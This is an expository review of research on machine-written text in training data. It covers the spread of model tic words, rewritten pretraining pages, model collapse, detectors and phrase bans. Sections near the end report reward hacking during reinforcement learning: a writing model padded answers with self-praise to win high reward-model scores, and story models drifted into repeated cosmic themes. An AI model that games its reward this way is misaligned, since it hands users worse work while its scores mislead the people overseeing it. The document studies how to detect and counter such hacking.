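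The comparison assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the 100 other words, which Yakura and colleagues concede they cannot guarantee, because a chatbot could change how people use almost any word. The method also attributes to ChatGPT the effect of anything else that favoured the studied words in the same months. The test with earlier dates makes a long-running trend unlikely, but cannot exclude another cause that began at about the same time as ChatGPT.

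Another problem is that the researchers judged whether speech was spontaneous from the middle of each episode, but counted an episode if "delve" appeared anywhere in it. A host might start by reading "Today we delve into" from a script, and a model may have written that script, so some of the rise could be machine text read aloud.

An experiment with 496 people avoids these difficulties. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed a pattern in its vocabulary. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But people also pick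 up words from human partners to a similar degree. The experiment used words that everyone already knew, and it measured the effect over minutes, so it does not show whether the preference lasts.

Speech changed much less than papers did. Even in science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in only 44% more episodes than expected, whereas in 2024 "delves" appeared in 28 times as many PubMed abstracts as expected. Direct editing by models probably caused most of the change in scientific writing, as Kobak and colleagues also supposed.

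### The fall of "delve"

In March and April 2024, several papers drew attention to words that ChatGPT over-used. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked such words in about 1.3 million arXiv abstracts. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline almost immediately, while "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. "Significant" is too common to arouse the suspicion that readers had learned to attach to "delve".

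Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that, and that authors were probably choosing among the model's suggestions or editing out the notorious words. Later models must also have contributed. When Yakura and colleagues had models revise abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" appearing by a factor of about 380 and GPT-4o by a factor of about 40, while GPT-5 slightly lowered them.

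The podcasts suggest that people also avoided "delve" in their own speech. Its use fell well below the old level. If speakers had only stopped hearing the word from chatbots, its use should have drifted back towards that level. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their old levels.

This fatigue could slow a tic word's spread under repeated selection, but only if people have learned to recognise the word. If a writer deletes "delve" from a draft and leaves the rest of the model's phrasing, the text is harder to identify as machine-written but still carries most of the model's patterns into later training data.

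### Human text as a source of new information

Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for models, because people now learn some of their words from models. That is true in principle, but the size of the effect matters. Suppose models use a word at 20 times the old human rate, people now use it at 1.5 times the old rate, and 35% of new text is generated. The word's overall rate is then about eight times the old one. A perfect filter for generated text would bring it down to 1.5 times, removing most of the excess but not restoring the earlier language. For "delve", such a filter might even leave the word rarer than it was before ChatGPT, if people avoid it in writing as they do in speech.

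Excluding machine text also means losing a growing share of the data. A developer who discarded every biomedical paper written with a model's help would lose about nine in ten of those from December 2025. The loss would also vary by country. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of South Korean papers in 2025 were written with the help of models, compared with 28% of British ones, so the remaining collection would over-represent countries where most researchers write in their first language.

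The measurements show that models write a large share of new web text and that word use has changed, but harm to the next models is an inference. Dolezal and colleagues call model collapse an "empirical concern" for pretraining on recent web pages, but they did not train a model on the pages they collected. They also leave open whether the damage seen when a model trains on its own output would occur when it trains on text from many different models.

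Older pages dilute any effect. Hugging Face, a company that builds open datasets for pretraining, combined 96 Common Crawl snapshots, totaling about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Common Crawl produces roughly one snapshot a month, so these go back well before ChatGPT. A developer who trains on a complete recent snapshot faces a figure closer to Pew's 10% than to its 35%. The 35% figure matters more to a developer who collects only new pages, perhaps to teach a model about recent events.

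To test directly whether recent web text passes on machine wording, researchers could pretrain three identical small models, one on pages from 2021, one on the same amount of text from 2026, and one on 2026 pages that a detector had classified as human. They could then count the style words in each model's output. The third model would show how much of the machine wording remains in text that appears to be human.

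## Human text rewritten by models for pretraining

Developers deliberately add trillions of tokens of generated text to pretraining data, in addition to the generated text that web crawlers collect by accident. Usually they have a model restate a web page written by a person, for example as an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. This practice provides the best evidence that large amounts of generated text can improve a model.

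### Rewritten pages and invented textbooks

In one example from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, to rewrite an untidy shop page for a Porsche engine part as a full article in Wikipedia-style English. The article repeats the page's facts in connected sentences, such as which model years the part fits and which two finishes it comes in. It also ends by calling the part "an ideal choice" for owners who want better performance, a line that was not on the shop page.

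Given another prompt, the rewriter produced questions and answers about the same page. One question is about the cooling area of the original part, but the answer, "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", describes a different part. A rewriter can add mistakes as well as formulaic phrases, but nearly all the content still comes from the page.

Kang and colleagues made synthetic textbooks by having Mistral draft a ten-chapter outline from a web page, then write each chapter from the outline alone. A page about a baseball team's spring training led to an outline whose last chapter covers the team's future. To write that chapter, Mistral has to rely on whatever facts it learned in training.

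Rewriting human text brings in information from outside the model with every page, while a textbook generated from a short prompt mostly restates what the model had already learned. The OLMo-2 models that got slightly worse when trained on their own text had even less outside information, because their generation started from at most 64 tokens of human text.

### From textbooks to trillions of rewritten tokens

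Generated textbooks attracted attention first. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style text, and they beat models up to ten times their size, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Hugging Face released Cosmopedia, an open collection of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the model Mixtral. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and others introduced WRAP, which used smaller models to rephrase web pages, and reported that it made pretraining more than three times as fast.

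Developers soon used rewriting on a much larger scale. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA applied five rewriting prompts to web pages of fairly high quality and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and rewritten web pages together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. These figures include the original pages, so the rewritten share must be lower.

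*Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot splits long passages into pieces and has a model rewrite each one with the earlier pieces in view, varying the requested style and perspective. Moonshot then checks whether each rewritten passage still means the same as its source. A rewrite's content can be checked against the source, but nothing comparable exists for checking its wording.

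Moonshot tested the method with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. An early version of K2 answered 23.8% correctly after training on the original encyclopedia text ten times, 27.4% after training on a single rewritten version ten times, and 28.9% after training on ten rewritten versions once each. About 70% of the gain came from a single rewrite, even though it was repeated ten times. Making the facts easier to learn may therefore have mattered more than avoiding the diminishing returns of repetition, which was Moonshot's reason for rewriting.

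### How much of the gain comes from rewriting

*BeyondWeb* compares several kinds of generated text. In each case, 40% of the training text was generated and 60% came from RedPajama, a collection of lightly filtered web pages. These are the results for models with 3 billion parameters:

| Generated part of the training text | Average score on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (web pages only) | 53.5 |
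| WRAP-style questions and answers from RedPajama pages | 55.3 |
| Cosmopedia | 55.8 |
| NVIDIA's rewrites of high-quality pages | 58.8 |
| DatologyAI's rewrites of high-quality pages | 60.8 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DatologyAI's mixture scored 7.1 points higher than one trained on web pages alone. It matched the web-only model's final score after 23 billion tokens instead of 180 billion, a speed-up of 7.7 times.

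Rewritten ordinary pages did no better than Cosmopedia. The two strongest sets started from pages the developers had already selected for quality, so some of their advantage may come from the selection. The table has no row for those selected pages in their original wording.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, made a fairer comparison. They had a small model rewrite web pages rated highly for educational value, then trained new models on equal amounts of originals and rewrites. Each new model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens.

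| Second half of the training text | Average score on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| More of the original pages | 11.8 |
| Encyclopedia-style prose | 13.1 |
| Tutorials | 14.3 |
| Questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

Runs with different random seeds varied by less than half a point, so rewriting clearly helped even when the source pages were the same. But the formats that resemble exam questions gained the most, and Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the benefit may come from matching the benchmarks' format. The 1.3-point gain from encyclopedia-style prose is probably a better guide to what clearer wording contributes.

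Rewriting can also make poor pages useful. When the second half consisted of tutorials based on pages with low educational ratings, the model scored 13.0, still higher than the 11.8 from good pages alone. *From Data to Device* (2026), about a small German-language model, similarly found that rewritten low-quality pages were about as useful as pages that were better to begin with.

Rewriting text does not always improve results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared three datasets in a late stage of training: original pages, questions and answers generated from those pages, and a mixture of both. The average scores were 0.440 for the originals, 0.441 for the questions and answers, and 0.439 for the mixture. The developers chose the originals, which did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

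### The best share of rewritten text

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to find out how much generated text to use. In their main experiments, encyclopedia-style rewrites, questions and answers, or textbooks made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the training text. The rest was unfiltered web text from Common Crawl. They measured each model's loss on human text from sources such as books, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and fitted the results for models of one size with

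$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. *B* and β describe how quickly the loss approaches *E* as *D* grows.

Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. But with one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster at larger training budgets. In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedia-style text was about 30%.

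A speed-up of this size can reflect a small difference in loss. Suppose β is 0.3 and the model's loss is 0.2 above the floor. Halving that excess with more web text would take about ten times as many tokens, so a mixture that lowers the loss by 0.1 would count as about ten times faster.

Models trained only on textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text, and a mixture with 67% textbooks also did worse. A mixture with 33% textbooks did better than web text only after about 20 billion tokens. For small models and budgets, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

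Larger rewriters helped little. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced better training text than the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion one, and its encyclopedia-style rewrites were worse. Niklaus and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter rewriter was enough for most prompts. These results make sense if the knowledge comes from the original page and the rewriter only has to present it clearly.

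The two studies disagree about the best share of rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest benchmark scores with 60% to 80%, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The most likely reason is that Kang and colleagues measured loss on human text instead. Training on clearly stated facts raises benchmark scores, and rewriting makes such facts more common. Loss on human text also depends on predicting how people write, and a model has less chance to learn that when human pages make up only 30% of its training text.

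### Why another study found harm

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, concluded that models get worse as the share of generated text rises. They pretrained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 50 billion tokens, taking human text from Dolma, a large open collection, and generated text from Cosmopedia.

| Generated share | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on Project Gutenberg books | Average score on seven tasks |
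|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.3 | 16.9 | 41.7 |
| 25% | 25.9 | 18.0 | 40.7 |
| 50% | 27.6 | 19.7 | 41.6 |
| 75% | 30.7 | 22.8 | 41.2 |
| 100% | 46.1 | 50.1 | 40.3 |

Zhu and colleagues call this "non-iterative model collapse" because the damage appears after a single round of training. Perplexity on the Gutenberg books tripled when generated text replaced all the human text, while the average task score fell by only 1.4 points. A developer who looked only at task scores could easily miss how much worse the model had become at predicting human prose.

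Zhu and colleagues and Kang and colleagues mostly agree when each kind of generated text is considered separately. Cosmopedia is much closer to Kang's textbooks than to rewritten pages, and both studies found that a model trained only on such text predicts human writing badly. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues class rewriting as "semi-synthetic" and say that it improves training.

Zhu's models got worse when Cosmopedia made up a quarter of their training text, but Kang's eventually improved when generated textbooks made up a third. Kang's unfiltered web pages were probably easier to improve on than Dolma, the human text Zhu used. Zhu's models were also small, and Kang found that small models did best with very few textbooks. Adding each kind of generated text to the same filtered human text, at several model sizes, could separate these causes.

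Zhu and colleagues also found that Cosmopedia lacks the high-perplexity texts found in human data. Its texts had perplexities below about 14 under Llama-3-8B, while those of human texts ranged from near 1 to over 100. Selecting the generated texts that most resembled human ones did not help, probably because selection cannot recover kinds of writing that the generator never produced.

### Editing only the predictable tokens

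Zhu and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the human text and changing a few of its tokens. A model reads the text and calculates the probability *q* of each token, given the tokens before it. Then

$$\text{edited token} = \begin{cases} \text{original token} & q < p \\ \text{new draw} & q \ge p \end{cases}$$

where *p* is a threshold, set at 0.99, and the new draw comes from the model's eight most probable choices. The rule keeps every surprising token, including the rare words in the tail, and redraws only those that the model found almost certain. The idea is that these easy tokens have little left to teach.

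As stated, the rule should change very little of the text. If the model gives the original token a probability of at least 0.99, a new draw returns the same token at least 99 times in 100. In the biomedical text that Zhu and colleagues edited, 27% of tokens had a probability above 0.9, so fewer than three tokens in a thousand should change. Their published example has more changes than that, which is hard to reconcile with the rule. For instance, "count" is replaced by "calculate", and a phrase is shortened to "unique words".

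The measured gains are small too. Pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on six billion edited tokens raised its average score on eight tasks from 32.75 to 33.11, and several of the individual scores were close to chance. Editing made a larger difference in continued training on biomedical text, raising the score from 38.83 to 40.89. But in a separate comparison of thresholds on biomedical text, a run with *p* at 0.99 averaged 38.69, so differences of this size may be noise.

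Zhu and colleagues also proved, for linear regression, that the error after any number of editing rounds is at most twice the first model's error:

$$E_{\text{edit}} \le \frac{2\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

The proof assumes that no data point changes more than once, so all the edits together can add no more error than the original noise did. It doesn't use the model's confidence, so any other rule that edited each point at most once would have the same guarantee. The method looks safe mainly because it changes the human text very little.

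### What rewriting does to style

These studies provide little evidence about whether the resulting models write well. *BeyondWeb*'s 14 benchmarks test subjects such as science, common sense and reading comprehension. The researchers score a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the permitted answers, so it never has to write a sentence. SimpleQA tests factual recall. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human prose, and their best mixtures improved those predictions. This is good evidence that some rewritten text need not damage a model's knowledge of how people write. But an over-used word barely changes average loss, and the team acknowledges that it did no in-depth human evaluation.

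Rewriting appears to make the training text less varied. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower vocabulary in their generated text than in Common Crawl. *From Data to Device* reports that its German rewrites came to 73 billion tokens, down from 84 billion in the originals, and that the missing material probably included colloquial language. Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained with rewritten text did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense, than models trained on a good collection of ordinary web pages. They attribute this partly to the loss of linguistic variety.

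Niklaus and colleagues also found that, of 10,000 word problems by a small Qwen3 model, 7,619 opened with the heading "Problem:", while those by SmolLM2 had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, every Qwen3 output had both a problem and a solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Models trained on SmolLM2's text nevertheless performed better, which the researchers attribute to the text's variety. SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting, which could explain the result instead. A repeated heading is also weak evidence that the prose itself varies little.

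All of these counts come from the training text, and none of the studies measured the prose of the models trained on it. The effect could be large, because a rewriter that supplies 30% of the training text can make the words it overuses several times as common overall, as generated pages can on the web. But a model may learn to use that wording only in encyclopedia-like passages. To test whether the rewriter's style carries over into ordinary replies, researchers could take two of the models from Niklaus's experiments, one pretrained with rewrites and one without, and fine-tune both on the same human-written answers.

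Those habits can also spread between companies. NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B for all the rewriting in its public dataset Nemotron-CC-v2.1. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model whose pretraining text included that dataset. About 70% of the model's pretraining text came from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections, which also contain code and original web pages, so the rewritten share is smaller. Still, if several developers train on the same rewrites, their models could acquire the same habits, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal them.

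## Filters and penalties aimed at named faults

A developer who cannot define good prose can still recognise some bad prose, such as a paragraph that repeats itself or a phrase that appears in every story. Several methods remove such faults without changing the rest of the text. They work only if the fault is specific enough to identify, and "slop", the popular word for tiresome machine prose, is not. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study in which people labelled texts as slop or not, and agreement between pairs of labellers ranged from a kappa of −0.15, worse than chance, to 0.29. The benchmark covers only patterns that a program can count, but its ranking of 18 models still changed with the kind of writing and the weight given to each count.

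### Filtering out repetition without a model

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, measures repetition with an estimator that needs nothing except the text. Start at word *i* of a document and read on until the sequence of words is one that has not occurred earlier. If this takes Λ<sub>i</sub> words, and the document has *n* words, its estimated entropy rate (the amount of new information per word) is

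$$\hat{H} = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i}$$

In "the dog saw the dog saw the cat", the shortest sequence starting at the fourth word that doesn't appear in the first three words is "the dog saw the", so Λ is 4 there. The eight values of Λ add up to 17, and the score is 24/17, or about 1.4 bits. Eight different words would score 3 bits.

Mitchell had Llama-3.1-8B write 80 long documents on 40 topics, fine-tuned it on half of them, and repeated this for six generations without any human text. The chains differed only in how a program selected the half. These are the changes by the sixth generation, compared with random selection:

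| Documents selected for | Distinct three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own uncertainty | +7% | +4% | −3% |
| Resistance to file compression | +17% | +17% | −7% |
| High entropy rate | +42% | +30% | −19% |

The changes in the first row could be chance. Selecting by the model's own uncertainty failed because, at the start, uncertainty depended mostly on how familiar the topic was. After one round of fine-tuning, uncertainty was about the same for everything the model wrote. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.17 to 0.13, and the ranking became close to random.

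A filter that chose the documents with the fewest repeated four-word sequences also did no better than random selection, although it targeted the fault directly. This may be because a copied passage of *L* words adds about *L*²/2 to the sum in Mitchell's formula, so long copies lower the score far more than scattered short ones.

The filter slowed the decline but did not stop it. The documents it chose from the original model averaged 3.98 bits, while the sixth generation averaged 1.43 with the filter and 0.79 without it. Filtered documents also became slightly more similar to one another than randomly selected ones, and scores on a common-sense test fell equally in all three main chains. Mitchell ran each chain only once with this model, though results were similar with a smaller Llama.

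The method also measures novelty only within a document, so it misses a phrase that appears once in every document. One of Mitchell's examples of a successful result has an unusually high score of 5.07 bits, yet it includes "her voice barely above a whisper", one of the best-known clichés of machine fiction.

### Weighting text by a detector

A detector of machine writing can respond to a whole style without anyone listing its faults. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used one on mixtures of human and generated text whose origin the developer does not know. If *q*<sub>i</sub> is the detector's probability that a model wrote text *i*, the text's share of the training draws is

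$$w_i = \frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j (1-q_j)^b}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

where *t* is the score above which the detector classifies a text as generated. The best *t* was 0.867, because the detector had learned from mostly generated examples and leaned towards that verdict. This makes *b* about 7.5. The researchers then drew texts by weight, using none more than ten times, until they had a training set half as large again as the mixture.

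They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 on Wikipedia articles and generated continuations for nine generations. When one-third of the mixture was human text, GPT-2's perplexity on human articles rose from 29.2 to 31.3 without weighting and to 29.5 with it. When half the mixture was human text, training on all of it with weighting did better than training on the human half alone. This fits Bakshi and Chakraborty's finding that deleting generated text can do more harm than keeping it. But the weighted set was three times the size of the human half, so longer training may explain some of the advantage.

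Drayson and colleagues did not measure how much harm false positives do. Their detector was right about 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text and 86% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a developer deletes every page flagged by a detector that correctly classifies 86% of both human and generated pages. If 10 pages in 100 are generated, the developer would lose about 13 human pages while removing 9 generated ones. With newer detectors such as Graphite's, the developer would lose only one or two human pages.

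Weighting does not delete any text, but with *b* at 7.5 it comes close. A text with a score of 0.5 still counts as human by the detector's threshold, yet it gets about 1/84 of the weight of a text with a score of 0.1. Human writing that resembles a model's, perhaps because it is formal or formulaic, would lose the most weight and become rarer in the training data.

### Suppressing over-used phrases

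*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) targets particular words and phrases. Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit, then divided the frequency of every word and short phrase in the stories by its frequency in human text. In the stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human text. The comparison is rough for single words because the human figures come from general usage rather than fiction. The lists of overused words therefore also include "nodded" and "whispered", which are ordinary words in fiction.

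Models write in tokens, which can be parts of words, so banning one word can block others. If "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", banning that token also blocks every other word that starts with it. The Antislop sampler avoids this by waiting until a whole unwanted phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by a small factor and draws again from the plausible alternatives.

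The penalty factor can be mild enough to allow a word that the text needs. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.0005. A factor of 0.01 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which leaves "Mural" about a twentieth as likely. If the sampler discards tokens less than a tenth as likely as the top one, it discards "Mural" and keeps "Tapestry".

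All this backing up is slow. With 1,000 banned patterns, the model produced text 69% more slowly, and with 8,000 it was 96% slower. Paech and colleagues therefore used the sampler to make training data. Each time it backs up, it records the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \ln\!\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

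where Δ<sub>c</sub> is the lead of alternative *c* over the rejected token, in the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Once the lead reaches *m*, the weight is zero and the training stops pushing. With *m* at 2, an alternative ends up about seven times as probable as the rejected token. Further terms penalise changes to the scores of all other tokens.

The researchers call this final token preference optimization (FTPO) and compared it with ordinary DPO on the same examples:

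| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO clearly does much less damage than DPO. But both quality scores came from model judges, and the short-story rubric mostly covered spelling, coherence and repetition. Removing about nine-tenths of the clichés hardly changed the score, so either the judge does not penalize clichés or their replacements were no better. A developer who wants better prose, not just fewer clichés, needs a positive standard, such as one drawn from expert writing.

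### Penalties written during reinforcement learning

A phrase list comes from text that a model has already written, but new faults appear during reinforcement learning as the model learns what its reward model overrates. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B-Base mainly on Chinese writing tasks, with a reward model that gave each response a single score. The model learned to write long responses and to end them by explaining how well they met the request. This self-praise took up 22% of the average response, compared with 10% for a model trained on example answers. Some responses became unreadable, yet the model scored highest in the comparison on WritingBench, a public benchmark.

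Jia and colleagues replaced the single score with a model judge that writes its own criteria, criticises two responses and scores both. During training, the judge compared each response with another picked at random from the same group. The trained model's responses were 31% shorter, and self-praise took up less than 5% of them.

The new judge was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on a fixed test, picking the preferred text in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs compared with 64.7%. But it held up better when a model trained against it. The evidence from people is weaker. When evaluators compared two models that had both started from SFT, they preferred the one trained with the new judge 28 times and the other 18 times, with 120 ties. That difference could be chance.

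Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, kept an ordinary reward model and added a written penalty whenever they found a new exploit. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write stories, using a reward model based on human preferences. Every five steps, another model, GLM 5.2, read 32 rollouts, with labels showing which ones the reward model had scored above their group's average. It looked for a flaw that the high-scoring rollouts shared and described it in a sentence or two. A smaller judge then checked every new rollout for each active penalty, and the reward became

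$$r = r_{\text{reward model}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

The method dropped a penalty once none of the sampled rollouts triggered it.

By step 10, GLM had described "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", in which characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or mean nothing. In its example, one character wants to die and the other replies that he is already dead. Later penalties covered stakes that grow to a cosmic scale (in one story, a sheep's survival prevented the destruction of a continent), villains who convert after one short speech, and guilty heroes who turn out to have saved many lives.

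Without penalties, the model's stories converged on one theme. By the end of training, almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Their score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8, while the score from the reward model kept rising. With penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

GLM also judged the benchmark, so it may have given higher scores for avoiding the faults it had itself described. Baldo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model trained for mental-health counselling, and two other judges confirmed that model's improvement. They did not run that check on the stories, and no human readers compared the stories.

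### Whether a banned habit returns in another form

Any of these methods may replace one fault with another, because once a developer removes a fault, as OpenAI did when it filtered out creature words, the model has to write something else in its place.

Character names in fiction offer a clean test because they are easy to count. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write about 45,000 stories and calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. They divided each model's names into those it gave to at least 2% of its characters before any intervention and all others.

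| Method | Shared name is an old favourite | Shared name is another name | English names found in a civil register |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Candidates checked against a running count | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

Banning some names led the models to repeat others. Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times, and a Gemma model already trained with Antislop used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but it used "Zorvath" 78 times after receiving a list of forbidden names.

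The ban cut the total chance of a shared name from about 7.3% to 1.6%, and more frequent matches among substitute names offset only about a sixth of what it had removed. These figures are more favourable than the conclusion Mozo Quesada and colleagues draw, that the ban displaces the problem instead of removing it. Some of the rise in matches among substitutes can be explained without any new fixation. If the banned names had belonged to 60% of characters and the others filled the gap in proportion, each other name would become 2.5 times as common, and its chance of matching would rise about sixfold. The clearer drawback was that models invented more names, because the ban had removed many of the real ones they knew.

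The method in the last row can catch substitutes as they appear. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program rejects any set with a name that is already too common in the model's earlier stories or in the current run. This took 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally. Asking for several candidates with probabilities, as in *Verbalized Sampling*, cut shared names by 89% on its own, and the full method cut them by 95%.

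The evidence is thinner for ordinary phrases. Antislop's reported reductions cover only the patterns on the original list. The software can search again for newly overused phrases after the first ban, but the published settings for the 2,000-pattern run allowed no such additions. One result suggests that substitution was limited. When Paech and colleagues compared models' lists of overused words and phrases, the list for their retrained Gemma was closer to those of human authors than any other model's.

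Substitution is probably a greater danger in reinforcement learning, because the reward that favoured the first habit still favours similar ones. The story penalties seem to show this happening with length, since they target several different ways of making a story longer. GLM wrote a penalty for overlong stories at step 25 and another for repeated confrontations at step 30. The plain length penalty lapsed, then returned at step 45, aimed at repeated epilogues. Later penalties covered stories that grow into the history of a worldwide movement and chains of revelations that each need another explanation.

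Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. In the counselling task, they retrained it after adding about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the known faults. The new run again ended with rising reward and falling benchmark scores, and most of the faults were new. This is the strongest evidence that correcting a fixed list of faults is not enough. But when penalties could keep changing, the new faults that replaced the penalised ones did not cancel the gains. On the benchmark's 1-to-6 scale for natural, unformulaic replies, the model trained with penalties ended at 3.66 and the one trained without them at 2.52.

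A growing list of penalties can still miss a rare habit. GLM can propose a penalty only after finding the flaw in at least two of the groups it samples. If one answer in a hundred contains a tic word, two or more of the 32 sampled rollouts will contain it only about 4% of the time. In the counselling run, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it did without penalties until a penalty covered it.

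## Scoring rules learned from expert writing

Penalising faults, however many, doesn't give a model a standard for what to write instead. Good human writing is an obvious source for one. Published papers, prize-winning novels and carefully reviewed encyclopedia articles already exist in large numbers, and most were written without any model in mind. A program can mark a mathematics answer wrong if it differs from the known solution, but a paragraph that differs from an expert's may be just as good, so somebody still has to turn the expert's example into a test of quality.

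*Aligning Autoresearch*, which researchers at Meta and three universities published on 30 October 2026, uses a method called Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR). The method learns to generate rubrics that rank expert writing above a model's, then trains the model to score well on those rubrics.

### Judges that preferred the model's sections

The researchers took well-written computer science papers and removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the conclusion. A model then read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement of about the same length. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both wrote replacements and judged them against the originals. The judges saw each pair in both orders and were asked simply which version was better. They preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

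Using an ordinary rubric made this worse. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for generating a rubric for each paper, and with those rubrics the model's section scored higher than the human author's every time. Such rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A model that summarized the whole paper in the introduction got credit for each item, while the human author lost credit for saving the details for later.

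The experts in *LitReview Arena* chose the human draft in 77% of comparisons with a winner, so it is reasonable to doubt the judges, at least for sections on related work. The judges could still have been right, since the model's sections may have been better.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using checklist-style rubrics as rewards, a middle ground between answers that a program can verify and preferences between whole responses. Models can also write the rubrics. For *Writer-R1* (2026), Qwen3-32B produced rubrics for 19,000 writing prompts, and a four-billion-parameter model learned to produce similar ones. With one of the models tested, responses revised using the small model's rubrics scored 0.864, compared with 0.838 for human-curated rubrics. However, a rubric that a model writes without reference to expert text can just reflect the model's own idea of good writing.

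### Revising the rubrics until experts win

RL-XAR has six steps:

1. Collect passages by experts, along with the text around them.
2. Have a model write a rival for each passage.
3. Have a model generate a rubric for each case, and have a judge score both passages.
4. Revise the instructions for generating rubrics until the experts score higher.
5. Train the writer on the resulting rubrics by reinforcement learning.
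6. Have the improved writer produce new rivals and return to step 3, until no revision can put the experts ahead.

Each rubric has four to six criteria, with weights *w*<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1. The judge gives a passage *x* a score *s*<sub>i</sub> from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and a program calculates

$$S(x) = \ell(x)\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x)$$

where ℓ is 1 if the passage is between 88% and 115% of the expert's length and falls to 0 over a further 20%. The expert's passage always gets full credit for length because its own length is the target. Step 4 tries to maximise the gap, which is the average of *S*(expert) − *S*(model) over all the cases.

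Another model, Kimi K2.6, revised the instructions. It received the current version, the average scores and the judge's one-line reasons, but not the passages. The researchers asked it to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". They also limited the length of the instructions so that it would have to combine criteria instead of adding new ones.

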